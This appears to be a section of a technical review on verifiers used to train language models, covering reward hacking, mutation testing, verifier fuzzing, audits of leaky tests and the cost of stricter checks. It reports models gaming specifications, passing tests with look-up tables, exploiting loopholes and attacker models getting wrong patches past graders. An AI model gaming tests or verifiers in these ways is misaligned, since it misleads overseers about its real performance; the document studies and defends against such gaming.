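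This experiment is a counterexample to the idea that a fixed formula is safe and a learned judge is not. But the result for the judge comes from a single run, and the judge only had to identify which features an explanation cited, so the result is weak evidence about judges that have to decide whether an essay or a large program is good.

Even the exact reward could favor padded explanations, so a designer who wanted concise ones would have needed a different formula. On real authorization policies that were not in the training data, the model that had learned to pad its explanations got the highest $F_1$ score, 0.779. It cited nearly every feature, which raised recall by enough to outweigh the loss of precision.

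### Learned and fixed verifiers compared

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, is the best-known evidence against learned rewards. They used one learned reward model as the "true" reward and trained others to imitate it. According to Mitsuhashi and colleagues, the gap between the imitation and the true reward depended predictably on how far training had moved the language model from its starting point. Since the imitations were meant to reproduce the true reward, this gap came from estimation errors and not from a requirement the designers had left out.

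*From Accuracy to Robustness*, a more recent paper, found that models hacked a learned verifier but not a rule-based one. Egashira and colleagues note that language-model verifiers in that paper had judged a fixed set of answers more accurately than rules did. Accuracy on ordinary answers is weak evidence of accuracy on the unusual answers that models may find during training.

Plesner and colleagues nearly isolated the effect of estimation errors. They replaced the program that ran the MBPP tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass, so both were meant to check the same requirements. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the final score was 0.869, compared with 0.884 when the tests were run. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it was 0.652, and the judge's scores kept rising as true performance fell. They did only one run with each judge, but the results suggest that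 estimation errors can be almost harmless or very harmful, depending on the judge.

A learned verifier can also detect errors that a fixed check misses. *ContextRL* (2026) used a reward model to find responses whose final answers matched the reference despite mistakes in the reasoning. The model flagged 8.9% of about 230,000 responses in one pass through the training data, though some of these flags may be wrong.

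*Right in the Right Way* (2026) added a learned reward to the flawed test in *Countdown-Code*. The learned reward encouraged responses that resembled a set of demonstrations, 10% of which contained hacks. Training on the test alone quickly led to hacking. With the learned reward added, hacking was minimal and true performance was nearly as good as with a reward based on the correct answers. The learned proxy therefore reduced the gaming of an exact objective, but only because most of the demonstrations were good.

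### Gaming by models trained to reason

Researchers can also look for the effects of training in released models. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four open-weight models with versions trained further in reasoning. They tested the models in eight settings, including programming problems with one wrong test, a sales job with an unreachable quota, and a customer-service job in which the model could avoid asking unhappy customers for a rating.

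The later model gamed the specification more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in the programming settings and 43% in the others. Many of the models' training tasks involved programming, so the models may have learned similar shortcuts from those tasks.

The study doesn't show that exact verifiers caused the whole increase. All the later models were trained with verifiable rewards, but some were also trained with learned reward models, and one was separately trained on preferences. Some earlier models were also too weak to get far enough in the more complicated tasks to game them.

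Giving a model more time to reason had a smaller effect. All six models tested at both low and high reasoning effort gamed more often at high effort, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped for three of them. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming.

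## Measuring and narrowing the gap

Before training a model, a designer can estimate how often the verifier would reward wrong outputs by giving it outputs known to be wrong and counting how many it accepts. The estimate depends heavily on where those outputs come from.

### Mutation testing

In mutation testing, a tester makes copies of a correct program, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. A test "kills" one of these mutants by failing on it, and a mutant that passes every test survives. Here is a correct merge program in Python:

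```
def merge(a, b):
    r, i, j = [], 0, 0
    while i < len(a) and j < len(b):
        if a[i] <= b[j]:
            r.append(a[i]); i += 1
        else:
            r.append(b[j]); j += 1
    return r + a[i:] + b[j:]
```

The merge function repeatedly copies the smaller of the two lists' next elements, then adds whatever remains of either list. The table shows five mutants of the function and whether each of two oracles accepts their outputs for [1, 3, 3] and [2, 5].

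| Change | Output | Order and length checks | Comparison with the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| `<=` becomes `>=` | [2, 5, 1, 3, 3] | killed | killed |
| last line omits `b[j:]` | [1, 2, 3, 3] | killed | killed |
| last line omits `a[i:]` | [1, 2, 3, 3, 5] | survives | survives |
| `r.append(b[j])` becomes `r.append(a[i])` | [1, 3, 3, 3, 5] | survives | killed |
| `<=` becomes `<` | [1, 2, 3, 3, 5] | survives | survives |

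The last change only affects which of two equal numbers the program copies first, so the output is the same for every input. Testers call this an equivalent mutant and exclude it. The mutation score is the share of the remaining mutants that the tests kill. The order and length checks kill 2 out of 4, and the comparison kills 3 out of 4.

A second test with the two lists swapped kills the mutant that omits `a[i:]`, raising the scores to 3 and 4 out of 4. No further input would let the order and length checks catch the mutant that copies the wrong element, because it always returns a sorted list of the right length. For this reason, Staats and colleagues treat mutation adequacy as a property of the tests and the oracle together.

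*Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) notes that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a mutant is equivalent. Sion and April excluded mutants that none of their visible or hidden tests detected, assuming these were probably equivalent. This is practical, but it also excludes real faults that all the tests miss. A team that had only the order and length checks would discard the mutant that copies the wrong element and report a perfect score.

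### Why mutants can underestimate an optimiser

The two comparison tests kill every non-equivalent mutant in the table, but a program that just looks up the two answers also passes both. Mutation testing relies on the coupling effect, the assumption that tests which catch small faults will also catch most complicated ones. *AgentAssay* (2026), which applies mutation testing to AI agents, makes its guarantee conditional on this assumption. The coupling effect, like the competent programmer hypothesis, is reasonable for human mistakes but may fail when an optimiser has selected a program for passing the tests.

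In the experiment by Sion and April, the tests that the programming model wrote for its own code had a median mutation score of 95.2% but caught only 85.1% of the planted faults. Each planted fault had to pass a small set of visible tests to be included, and even this mild selection made the faults harder to detect than ordinary mutants.

*Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) makes mutants more like an optimiser's output by showing a language model the existing tests and asking for a faulty program that passes them. A larger test suite then checks whether the program is wrong. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) instead generates mutants by fixed rules, so that the faults are independent of the models it tests. A designer could reasonably use both kinds because they serve different purposes.

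The measured gap also depends on the attacker's strength. Rajan originally reported that 14 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified accepted a wrong patch. A revision from November 2026 compares each patch's behaviour with that of the developers' fix. It removes three tasks from the count because the only patches that passed them were the fix itself, which leaves 11 of 49, or 22.4%. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the attacker, the rate averages 57.8% over three runs.

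Counting only differences on inputs that the issue describes lowers the rates to 8.2% and 21.8%. The revision also weakens Rajan's evidence that models pass tasks more often when the tests are weak. Random selections of 14 equally difficult tasks produced a gap as large as the original 14.1 points about 8% of the time.

Rajan also tried changing outputs instead of programs. For 40 scientific tasks, a script corrupted the reference results in 780 ways, for example by scaling numbers or shuffling rows, and ran each version through the task's grader. Five graders accepted wrong results. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value of each table, so it accepted a table whose computed locations were all "not a number". None of Rajan's one-shot attacks with a language model had broken these five graders. Attackers look for shortcuts to a pass, whereas systematic corruption also exposes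 fields that the grader doesn't check.

### Searching for both kinds of mistake

A mutation score ignores false rejections, so tests that fail on every program would get a perfect score. In *OASIs*, Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2018) describe a tool they first evaluated in 2016. It examines assertions, which are conditions that must hold at a certain point in a running program, and searches for false rejections and accepted errors in turn.

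One example program computes $x - y$ and asserts that the result differs from $x$. The tool turns the assertion into a branch that runs only when the condition fails, then uses a test generator to search for an input that reaches it. The generator finds $x = 1057$ and $y = 0$, for which the program correctly computes 1057, so the assertion is wrong.

To find errors that an assertion accepts, the tool mutates the program. It reports a mutant only if the mutation changes the value of some variable visible at the assertion, which excludes equivalent mutants. Another example program returns the larger of $a$ and $b$ and asserts that the result is at least as large as both. A mutant that returns $-a$ instead of $a$ gives 1 when $a = -1$ and $b = -110$, and the assertion still holds. The developer can fix the assertion by also requiring the result to equal one of the inputs.

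The developer repairs the assertion after each report and runs the tool again until it finds nothing more. A person has to do this because the tool cannot determine the intended behaviour, and a failed assertion may mean the program is wrong. The experiments uncovered four real bugs in Apache Commons Math, a Java library.

The average mutation score rose from 50.1% to 98.4%, usually within three rounds. However, mutants had also guided the repairs, so the final score is weak evidence about other kinds of fault. One of the researchers also acted as the developer.

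Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Validation of Oracle Improvement*, tested the method with other people. Without the tool, 39 participants judged whether an assertion rejected correct behaviour, accepted wrong behaviour or did neither. They were right 29% of the time, though the six professional developers among them were right 48% of the time. In a separate study, 29 people repaired assertions. Those with the tool made them fully correct in 33% of cases, compared with 21% for those without it. The tool seems to help, but most of the repaired assertions still had a flaw.

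### Auditing a verifier before training

Fuzzing tests a program by giving it many unusual or malformed inputs. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applied it to verifiers for arithmetic answers, short programs, and tool calls written in JSON, a common data format. Ray deliberately built 11 kinds of defect into them:

- *Arithmetic (four).* The verifier took the first number anywhere in the response, accepted unmarked answers, ignored contradictory answers or allowed too large a numerical error.
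- *Tool calls (four).* The verifier checked only that the required fields existed, ignored extra fields, missed duplicate fields or extracted a call from surrounding text.
- *Programs (three).* The verifier ran only visible tests, accepted printed text in place of a returned value or had no time limit.

The defective verifiers accepted 83% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs, while stricter versions accepted none. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary verifiers, because Ray wrote the incorrect outputs to exploit the defects. The repairs are more informative. For arithmetic, requiring a marked final answer cut the rate from 83% to 23%, adding a check for contradictions made no further difference, and tightening the numerical tolerance reduced it to zero.

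Ray also tested three existing tools. The answer checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All 10 mentioned the right number without presenting it as a final answer, so whether they were wrong depends on the required format. A checker based on the algebra library SymPy accepted none of the 60. jsonschema could not parse any of its 80 test cases, so its perfect record is meaningless.

Ray's comparison of the SymPy checker with math-verify shows no loss of coverage from strictness. Neither checker rejected any of the 40 correct answers, and the whole difference in their acceptance rates comes from the ten answers that Ray counts as wrong. Ray nevertheless presents the SymPy checker's lower overall acceptance rate as evidence of a trade-off between strictness and coverage.

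#### Predicting which tasks will reward wrong code

Before training small models on the leaky MBPP tests, Zhang audited the tests by having each model write 16 programs per exercise. Among the programs that passed an exercise's original tests, the share that failed the much larger set of additional tests was the exercise's leakiness. If eight programs pass the original tests and two of those programs fail the additional ones, the leakiness is 25%.

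The audit predicted well which exercises would reward failing programs during training. Across 216 exercises, the rank correlation between leakiness and the share of rewarded programs that failed the additional tests was 0.80, where 1 means identical rankings. For two other models, it was 0.81 and 0.70. Controlling for the difficulty of the exercises barely changed the main result. About half of the rewarded programs that failed came from 18 of the 250 training exercises.

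But 16 samples can miss a leak. Programs written during training exposed leaks in 74 exercises that had seemed to have none. The audit predicts how often the tests will reward failing programs, but it doesn't predict how much harm this will do, which was very small in Zhang's experiment.

The prediction worked because training mostly rewarded mistakes that the models were already making. It would fail for an exploit that the model discovers later. In the *Countdown-Code* experiments, most of the models hardly cheated before further training, so an audit of their answers would probably have missed the loophole that some of them later used heavily. Arunkumar V and Gandhudi's selection error uses constructed responses, so it doesn't depend on the model's current behaviour, but somebody has to think of the relevant mistakes.

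### What each remedy leaves open

An audit may suggest several ways to improve a verifier. The merge example shows what they can and cannot catch:

| Remedy | A wrong program it can catch | A wrong program that can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| More inputs | forgets the rest of the first list | a larger look-up table |
| More observed properties | returns only zeros | puts records with equal dates in the wrong order |
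| Oracles of different kinds | looks up the known answers, if one oracle uses new inputs | has a fault that every oracle misses |
| Withheld tests | looks up the visible answers | fails only on inputs outside both sets |
| Independent assurance | removes duplicates because its author misread "merge" | contains a misreading that the verifier shares |
| Learned judge | contains an obvious look-up table | contains a subtle fault in plausible code |

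All six can work less well once their results affect the reward. For example, a model can memorise any fixed set of inputs. A designer can prevent this by drawing new inputs for each attempt and computing the answers with a reference program, but training then does little to prevent errors on inputs that are rarely drawn.

An additional property can reject most wrong outputs and still accept one that is easy to produce. Suppose the merge verifier also checks that the output has the same total as the two inputs. For [1, 3, 3] and [2, 5], this reduces the number of acceptable lists of digits from 2,002 to 58, removing about 97% of the errors. But if the inputs can be any non-negative numbers, a program can return zeros followed by the total, such as [0, 0, 0, 0, 14], and pass all three checks every time. An optimiser needs to find only one such program. Comparing the output's elements with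 those of the inputs would reject these programs.

#### Combining oracles

Suppose one oracle accepts 10% of wrong outputs and another accepts 5%. If their mistakes are independent, requiring outputs to pass both lets through 0.5% of the wrong ones. If their mistakes overlap as much as possible, it lets through 5%. Training favours outputs that both accept, so the overlap can grow even if the mistakes were independent at first. Requiring both can also reject more correct outputs. If the oracles individually reject 3% and 4% of correct outputs, together they reject between 4% and 7%.

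A verifier that adds up points from several oracles is riskier than one that requires every check to pass, because a high score from one oracle can compensate for failing another.

#### Withholding tests

Training can fit a model to tests whose code it never sees if their results determine the reward. A withheld test remains independent only if nobody uses its results to train the model, choose between versions or decide when to stop training. Its score becomes weaker evidence the more often a team uses it for these purposes.

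A team can apply the same idea to attackers. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) uses AI agents to help repair verifiers, then tests the verifiers against stronger agents that took no part in the repairs. According to Rajan, the repairs reduced the success rate of Claude Opus 5's attacks on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, from 69.9% to 12.1%. Some of its attacks still succeeded, so resisting the weaker attackers was not enough.

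#### Independent assurance

Sion and April propose separating the agent that builds a program from the agent that verifies it. A person first approves a list of what the verifier must demonstrate. The verifier then writes tests from the specification without seeing the program, and cannot change them later. Next it reads the program and adds tests aimed at its weak points. When a test fails, the builder receives the input, the program's behaviour and the requirement it violated, but not the test code or a suggested repair.

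In one experiment, the tests written before the verifier saw the program caught more planted faults than the tests written afterward. Over five runs, only the earlier tests caught the fault in 27 cases, only the later tests did in 7, and both did in 186. The earlier stage also exposed ambiguities in the specification, with the verifier raising at least one question about it in 91% of runs.

The experiment could not measure how often the process would stop a wrong program, because there were none to stop. A fault in the software that ran the tests made 282 valid tests fail on every program, so the full process initially blocked correct programs in 14 of 15 runs. In one run, the builder identified the fault and refused to change its code.

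A builder could also special-case each reported counterexample and eventually pass without fixing the underlying fault. Sion and April limited the exchange to three rounds. They warn that a verifier rewarded for getting programs approved would have the same incentive as the builder.

#### Adding a learned judge

A judge can check for qualities that tests miss. If a response must pass both the tests and the judge, the judge cannot let through anything the tests reject. It can still reject good work, and training will favour test-passing responses that exploit its estimation errors. The judge in *EvilGenie* performed well, but on submissions that no one had optimised against it.

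Judges may also struggle to spot strong models' mistakes. Zhang asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro to distinguish correct programs from wrong ones that had passed the MBPP tests. The probability that it scored a correct program above a wrong one was 0.89 for programs by a small model but only 0.62 for its own, where guessing would give 0.5. Another strong model did about as badly on the same programs, so the reason is probably that strong models' mistakes are harder to see, not that DeepSeek-V4-Pro favours its own programs. However, the two sets of programs differ in other ways, and the study covers only two strong models.

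A language model's judgment cannot replace running a test. In Rajan's study, a language model judged whether newly written tests blocked known wrong patches. Of its yes answers, 61 could be checked by running the tests, and 31 of those were correct.

#### Rewarding better tests

Designers can also reward a model for finding gaps in tests. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) has a model write tests for its own patch and rewards it for killing mutants of the patch. In one example, a test that checks only whether the reported error is gone kills at most one of eight mutants. A mutant counts as killed only if an assertion fails, so making the program crash earns no reward.

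A reward for kills alone would encourage tests that reject everything. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* therefore keeps a test only if the original program passes it. But if that program is wrong, this rule can leave the mistake undetected. SpecRL has the same limitation.

### What stricter checks cost

Let $p$ be the share of outputs that are correct, $a$ the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, and $b$ the share of correct outputs that it rejects. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong is

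$$\frac{(1-p)\,a}{(1-p)\,a + p\,(1-b)}.$$

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are correct. A lenient verifier that accepts 5% of wrong outputs and rejects 2% of correct ones accepts 40 wrong outputs and 196 correct ones, so about 17% of what it accepts is wrong. A stricter verifier that accepts 1% of wrong outputs and rejects 30% of correct ones accepts 8 wrong outputs and 140 correct ones. About 5% of what it accepts is wrong, but it rejects 56 more correct outputs than the lenient verifier.

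| Verifier | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected | Errors among accepted, 20% correct | Errors among accepted, 2% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 5% | 2% | 17% | 71% |
| Strict | 1% | 30% | 5% | 41% |
| Strict in the wrong places | 4% | 30% | 19% | 74% |

The base rate matters as much as the verifier. On a hard task where only 2% of outputs are correct, most of what the lenient verifier accepts is wrong. The last row shows that a stricter verifier can increase the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. It accepts fewer wrong outputs than the lenient one, but the number of correct outputs it accepts falls by a larger proportion.

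False rejections also weaken the training signal. With eight responses per group and 20% of responses correct, the lenient verifier accepts at least one correct response in about 83% of groups, and the strict one does in 70%. On the hard task, the figures are about 15% and 11%. Sampling more responses can make up for random rejections, but not for a verifier that always rejects a particular valid solution.

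This trade-off can be avoided. Adding the check on elements to the merge verifier removes errors without rejecting any correct merge. A new check rejects correct solutions when it requires something that the task does not, such as a particular wording or a detail of the reference solution. Running each new check on several different correct solutions before training can reveal such requirements, which a single reference solution may happen to meet.

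The rates also describe only the outputs that the designer measured. Suppose the model learns a loophole during training, and the strict verifier now accepts 20% of its wrong outputs instead of 1%. If 20% of all outputs are still correct, more than half of the outputs the verifier accepts are now wrong. A designer therefore needs to repeat the audit on new outputs throughout training, using checks that have not contributed to the reward.
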